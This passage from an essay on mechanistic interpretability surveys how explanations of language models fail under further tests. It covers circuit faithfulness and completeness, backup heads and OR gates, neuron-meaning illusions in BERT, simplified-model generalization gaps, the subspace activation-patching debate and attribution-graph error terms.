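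ARC would probably want an explanation of the missing half nat even if it took up 200 gigabytes. Whether people should want it too depends on what the half nat consists of. It might be millions of isolated facts, such as birthdays and the names of villages, which could never fit into 300 kilobytes. The manual could then just say that the model has memorized them, which is close to what Guest and colleagues mean when they say that the data are what we don't understand. But the average would be the same if the manual worked well on 95% of tokens and did worse by 10 nats on the other 5%, which could include all the chess, mathematics and computer code.

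An average can hide rare behaviour almost completely. Suppose the model does something dangerous on one token in a million, and the manual gives that behaviour a probability of one in a billion each time. The mistake adds about 21 nats of loss on that token but raises the average loss by only 0.00002. Someone could improve the manual until its loss matched the model's to three decimal places and still have no warning of what the model would do on that token.

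## How partial explanations of large models fail under further tests

No one has a complete explanation of a whole language model, so researchers usually try to explain one behaviour at a time. Often they look for a circuit, a subset of the network's components that they think produces the behaviour. To test it, they replace the output of every other component with a value that carries no information about the task and check whether the behaviour remains.

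*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) reports a circuit in GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. When the model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it continues with "Mary". The circuit that produces this answer consists of attention heads, components that move information from one token to another. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice, others pass on a signal to avoid John's position, and a last group, the name movers, copies the remaining name to the output.

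Wang and colleagues measured performance by the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John", averaged over many such sentences. Let F(M) be this difference for the whole model and F(C) the difference for the circuit. If K is a set of components, C \ K is the circuit without them. A good circuit should meet three criteria:

- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| is small, so the circuit does the task about as well as the model.
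- **Completeness:** for every set K of components in C, |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| is small, so the circuit and the model also respond alike to damage.
- **Minimality:** for every component v in C, there is some set K of the other components for which |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large, so each component matters at least when certain others are missing.

### A circuit with a backup

Suppose a network gets the name right if either of two components, A or B, is working. It scores 1 for the right name and 0 for the wrong one.

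| Circuit | Its score | Its score without A | The model's score without A | Could we drop a part and still score 1? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | No |
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes, either one |

A alone is faithful but incomplete, because B would take over in the real network if A failed. Adding B makes the circuit complete but larger than the task requires, so it is no longer minimal in the everyday sense. The minimality formula is more lenient. Both components pass, because A matters once B is removed, and B matters once A is removed. A component would fail only if it never mattered, whatever else was removed.

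Which circuit explains better depends on the question. If B does nothing until A fails, A explains why the network wrote "Mary" this time, and B is irrelevant. But an explanation of what would happen if we removed A has to include B.

When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name movers in GPT-2, the score fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit. They suspect the backups come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. The discovery narrowed the original explanation, because the name movers copy the name in the undamaged model but aren't necessary for the task.

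The finished circuit achieved 87% of the model's score, and each of its heads made a difference of at least 1% for some choice of K. It did worse on completeness. The circuit and the model responded similarly when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole groups, but a deliberate search found sets for which the gap between them reached 87% of the model's original score. Those sets usually mixed heads from several groups, and nobody could say what they had in common.

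The full circuit was less faithful to the model than a smaller one that left out the backup heads and the heads that push against the right answer. The smaller circuit came within 0.1 of the model's score of 3.56, while the full circuit was 0.46 away. Perhaps the effects of the helpful and harmful heads missing from the smaller circuit roughly cancelled each other. But the smaller circuit was easier to prove incomplete, because removing random sets of heads was enough to show it.

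The explanation did make one useful prediction. If GPT-2 answers by avoiding the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. Adding a sentence about Mary raised the share of cases in which the model gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" from 0.7% to 23%. With an added sentence about John instead, the share was 0.4%.

### Why searches miss the backups

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes circuits as combinations of AND, OR and ADDER gates. A component and its backup form an OR gate, while in an ADDER gate each component makes its own contribution. Researchers can look for important components by noising or denoising. Noising corrupts one component at a time during a normal run of the model, and denoising restores one component at a time during a run on a corrupted input.

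| Gate | Noising, one component at a time | Denoising, one component at a time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AND | Finds both | Misses both |
| OR | Misses both | Finds both |
| ADDER | Finds both | Finds both |

Noising, or corrupting, one input of an OR gate changes nothing, because the other input is enough to produce the output. Most methods rely on noising. Some remove components one after another without putting them back, so they drop one input of the gate and keep the other, which is now necessary. Chen and colleagues recommend searching with both noising and denoising and comparing the results. A connection that only denoising finds belongs to an OR gate, and one that only noising finds belongs to an AND gate. In their experiments, OR gates usually joined backup paths for the same function, while AND gates joined different functions that the task required.

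A simpler way to test completeness than the one Wang's team used is to remove the circuit from the model and see whether the model fails. Removing one input is enough to break an AND gate, so a circuit that includes only one of the two inputs to each AND gate could pass this test, even though it couldn't do the task by itself. The test is therefore useful only alongside a test of faithfulness.

### One neuron with several meanings

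Further data can also undermine an explanation of a single component. The earlier tests described here and in the next two sections date from 2021 to 2024 and used models that were small by the standards of 2026. They show how such explanations can fail, but not how often they fail for the largest current models.

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at which sentences most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. For neuron 221 in the last layer, the top sentences from the question-and-answer site Quora were all questions about what a song meant. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with a date and described an event, and those from novels described people taking things out of a pocket or briefcase. The Quora sentences alone suggest that the neuron detects questions about songs, but that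 explanation doesn't fit the sentences from the other two sources.

A wider test of the effect used 624,712 sentences from four sources. Annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set had been selected using the model or drawn at random. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and in only 14% of the random sets. On average, though, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four sources.

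Bolukbasi and colleagues also tested random directions, which are arbitrary weighted combinations of all the neurons. Annotators found patterns for 82% of these, so a pattern is no sign that a neuron has a special role. The researchers attribute these patterns to how the model arranges sentences. It puts similar sentences close together, and sentences from each source occupy their own region. The sentences furthest along a given direction are therefore probably close together and share a pattern, but the direction doesn't represent that pattern, and the furthest sentences from another source will share a different one.

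In Pollock's terms, the random directions undercut the inference from pattern to meaning, and the Wikipedia sentences rebut the conclusion about songs. The explanation fails as a general claim about what neuron 221 means. A much narrower claim survives, that the neuron responds strongly to Quora questions about songs.

### Simplified models outside their training conditions

Researchers often interpret a simplified version of a component instead of the component itself. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the simplified version keeps behaving like the original.

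Small transformers were trained to predict the right closing bracket in 200,000 strings of brackets, such as "([]){}", with 20 types of bracket and at most ten open at once. They were perfect on new strings like the training ones, nearly perfect on arrangements they hadn't seen, and about 75% accurate on deeper nesting.

An attention head determines which earlier token to attend to by comparing lists of numbers for the different tokens. One simplified model kept only the directions in which these lists varied most. With just four dimensions, it made almost the same predictions as the original model on familiar arrangements of brackets. It often disagreed with the original on unfamiliar arrangements, where the original still did well. The simplified lists seem to have kept coarse information, such as whether the number of open brackets was odd or even, but lost finer distinctions that the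 model needed for harder strings.

Another simplification erred in the opposite direction. The researchers replaced the trained heads' attention, which was spread over several tokens, with full attention to the top-scoring token. The simplified model matched the original on unfamiliar arrangements but was slightly more accurate on deeper nesting, so someone who trusted it would have overestimated the original's accuracy there.

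The team found a similar gap in larger models trained on Java code. Simplified heads matched the original less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The worst case was a head that seems to help the model repeat a word from earlier in the code. Simplifying it cut agreement on repeated words to 75% for Java and as low as 61% for another language. But deeper nesting in Java caused no noticeable gap, perhaps because programmers' code contains other clues to the correct bracket.

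Friedman and colleagues' tests showed that their simplified explanations predict the model well only under familiar conditions. They had chosen which dimensions to keep by looking at training data, and they think including unfamiliar data might close some of the gaps. Merging state 7 with the other states in Hoel's system creates a similar problem, because the merged description gives the right answer only while the inputs don't change.

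### A patch that creates its own pathway

Changing a component is a stricter way to find out what it does. In activation patching, researchers run a model on one sentence, save a component's activation, and insert it while the model processes another sentence. If the answer changes to match the first sentence, the component seems to carry the relevant information. Researchers can also patch a single direction within a component and leave the rest unchanged.

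Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can mislead, using a network with three hidden units. For an input x, the units take the values x, 0 and x, and the output is

0 × (first unit) + 2 × (second unit) + 1 × (third unit) = x.

The first unit is disconnected from the output, the second is dormant, and only the third normally carries the input to the output. Suppose we patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction that combines the first two units equally. The disconnected unit differs between the two inputs, so the patch activates the dormant unit as well. The units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 0 + 4 + 1 = 5. This seems to show that the network stores its input along that direction, although neither of the two units normally affects the output.

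They then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small. The Mary and John task requires the model to track which name came first. They used an automatic search to find a direction carrying this information in a layer of ordinary units (an MLP layer), and they found another in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. In the table, 0% in the middle column means the patch had no effect, and more than 100% means the model on average favored the wrong name.

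| What the team patched | Preference for the right name removed | Answers flipped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

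Patching the whole MLP layer worked less well than patching one direction in it, which shouldn't happen if the layer carried the information. Most of the direction's effect also disappeared when the part that can't affect the layer's output was removed. Such directions are easy to find because the layer has 3,072 units but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 of its dimensions can't affect its output. The search found an even more effective direction after the layer's weights were replaced with random numbers. The direction in the residual stream, by contrast, passed the same checks.

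Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They point out that the test of removing the disconnected part can reject a good direction. In the three-unit network, the third unit on its own also has a disconnected part, because raising it while lowering the second unit can leave the output unchanged. When they removed that part, the patch from 5 into 1 gave only 1.8.

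Removing part of a direction shortens it, and this figure depends on whether we then restore the length to 1, as Makelov's definition of a patch requires. If we do, the output is 5 and the third unit passes, but so does the misleading direction. The test therefore can't separate good directions from bad ones in this network, whether or not we restore the length. Makelov and colleagues had already conceded that the distinction is artificial in so small a network, because describing the same three units with different axes would swap the roles.

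Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to the GPT-2 experiment. They read a flip rate of 4.2% as a failure to find anything, since their own studies of other tasks reach about 85%. They also note that a patch can remove half of a model's preference without changing its answer, for example by lowering the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov's team had already argued that several components often share a signal, so a component could still matter if patching it removes only half the preference.

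When Zhengxuan Wu's team repeated the search, they got a flip rate of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP layer. Both sides therefore agree about where GPT-2 keeps track of the names. The finer measurements defeated the explanation that the MLP layer tracks them and supported the explanation that the residual stream does.

### Two explanations of the same networks

Researchers used proofs to judge between two explanations of the networks that combine reorderings. Given any two reorderings, a network has to work out the full result of applying one after the other. For example, if the first moves the third object to place 5, and the second moves whatever is in place 5 to place 2, together they move the third object to place 2.

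In 2023 Bilal Chughtai and colleagues argued that such networks represent each reordering as a matrix, a grid of numbers, and in effect multiply the matrices. In 2024 Dashiell Stander and colleagues argued that they sort reorderings into sets called cosets, such as all those that move the third object to place 5. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call these mechanisms inconsistent, but it can be hard to tell from a network's answers alone which one it uses. A matrix can record "third object to place 5" with a 1 in the right cell, and multiplying two such matrices combines the moves in the same way as using the cosets.

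Since Wilson Wu and colleagues got no useful guarantee from these explanations alone, both probably left out something the networks' accuracy depends on. Both could still be true, because a true description can be too incomplete to guarantee anything. For example, "the network multiplies matrices" puts no limit on how large the errors in the multiplication are.

Wilson Wu's team presented their work as a step towards unifying the two accounts. They found further structure that corrected both accounts.

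### What attribution graphs leave out

For larger language models, researchers often draw an attribution graph, which shows how strongly each part of the computation influenced later parts on one input. In many of these graphs, the parts are features, like those from a sparse autoencoder. Features rarely reproduce the model's activations exactly, so researchers put the remainder in an error term. If an activation is 10 and the features account for 8, the error term is 2.

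The error terms make the explanation's numbers match the model's, but they explain nothing because they are copied from the computational trace. Even small error terms can matter, because they occur at every layer. If features carry 95% of the influence through each of 20 layers and error terms carry the rest, only 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of the influence travels through features all the way. A graph could therefore leave most of a behaviour unexplained even though each layer looks well understood on its own.

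*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which divides a model's weights into simpler subcomponents, also acknowledges that its attribution graphs can't be used to compute the model's output without the model itself. A graph records how much one part influenced another, but not the rule that connects them. If it shows that part A contributed 3 and part B contributed 2, we still don't know what B would have contributed without A.

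The strengths can also be wrong. Many methods estimate them from the effect of a very small change. Suppose a unit outputs a + b but never more than 1, and a and b are both 1. Lowering either one to 0.99 has no effect, so the method gives both a strength of zero, even though removing both would reduce the output to 0. This unit is an OR gate, and Chen and colleagues found that methods of this kind miss OR gates completely when they use noising.

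Because of these limits, an attribution graph can give only a basic picture of how information flowed on one input, and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* recommends using it for that. The paper's future goal is graphs that include the rules and so could do the computation themselves.

### Circuits that don't transfer, and circuits that tie

Circuits can also fail when someone rewords the task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested circuits in GPT-2, each containing 5% of the model's connections, on variants of the Mary and John task. The usual score for a circuit is 1 if it performs as well as the whole model and 0 if it retains none of the model's performance.

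| Researchers found the circuit using | Score with two people | Score with filler text | Score with three people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two people | 0.07 | −0.41 | −0.62 |
| Filler text | 0.33 | 0.18 | −0.18 |
| Three people | −0.03 | −0.37 | −0.85 |

The circuit for two people scored only 0.07 on its own sentences and did much worse on sentences with three people. The circuit for three people got its worst score on the sentences used to find it. The rewording therefore can't be the main problem, because these circuits weren't good explanations to begin with. The search method estimates importance from small changes, so missed OR gates may partly explain the low scores.

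A larger circuit would probably score higher, since Chen and colleagues report that smaller circuits tend to be less faithful. But the score may not rise steadily. Adding half of an AND gate has no effect until the other half is included, and adding heads that reduce support for the right answer can lower the score, as may have happened in Wang's circuit.

A circuit with an excellent score may be one of many that score equally well. A circuit needs only one input from each OR gate to be faithful. If a model has ten OR gates with two inputs each, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally small circuits that do the task equally well. Search methods that stop at one of them can return a different circuit on each run. Adding detail removes this ambiguity, because only one circuit includes all the backup inputs.

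More detail of that kind doesn't help when several algorithms fit equally well. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines whether a network's behaviour has a unique explanation. In a common approach it describes, researchers propose an algorithm and look for activations that correspond to its variables. They then change a variable in the algorithm and the matching activations in the network, and compare the outputs. If the outputs always agree, the match is perfect. But another algorithm might fit just as well, because researchers have proposed, by hand, only a few of the vast number of possible algorithms.

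### A proposed logic of inference

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, argue that researchers need clearer rules for moving from a measurement to a claim about a mechanism. They start from the point that every result depends partly on how someone measured it, as the disagreement over flip rates illustrates. They then propose five principles:

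1. Treat the choice of what to study, such as neurons, features or circuits, as a hypothesis.
2. Distinguish information that a network contains from information that it uses.
3. Distinguish showing that a component matters from showing what it does.
4. Work out how the components depend on one another.
5. Check what stays the same across conditions and models, then reconsider the first choice.

Many of the examples come from neuroscience, where these problems arose earlier. When researchers briefly silence a certain region of a zebra finch's brain, the bird's singing suffers at once, but if they destroy the region permanently, the singing recovers. The immediate effect came from disturbing other circuits, so it didn't show that the region was necessary for song.

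Another example closely resembles an OR gate. While a mouse waits to make a planned movement, neurons on both sides of its brain show preparatory activity. When researchers briefly silenced one side, the activity quickly returned to normal. When they silenced both, it didn't recover before the wait ended. Either side can maintain the plan and restore the other, which the researchers couldn't have learned by silencing only one side.

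The fifth principle suggests trying a coarser explanation when explanations at one level keep changing. Hu and colleagues cite work in which sparse autoencoders trained separately on the same model found different features, though together the features covered much the same directions. In other studies, the algorithm in a circuit stayed fairly constant during training and across model sizes while the heads that carried it out changed. An explanation that names particular heads would fail for the next model, but one that describes the algorithm might still hold.

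The principles would have helped with several of the failed explanations. Under the second, researchers would check whether GPT-2 uses what they found in the MLP layer, and under the fifth, they would try neuron 221 on more than one source. But Hu and colleagues don't specify how many sources are enough, how high a flip rate should be, or when a team may stop repeating the loop, so Franklin-Hall's stop problem remains. They also haven't tested whether teams that follow the principles produce explanations that last longer.
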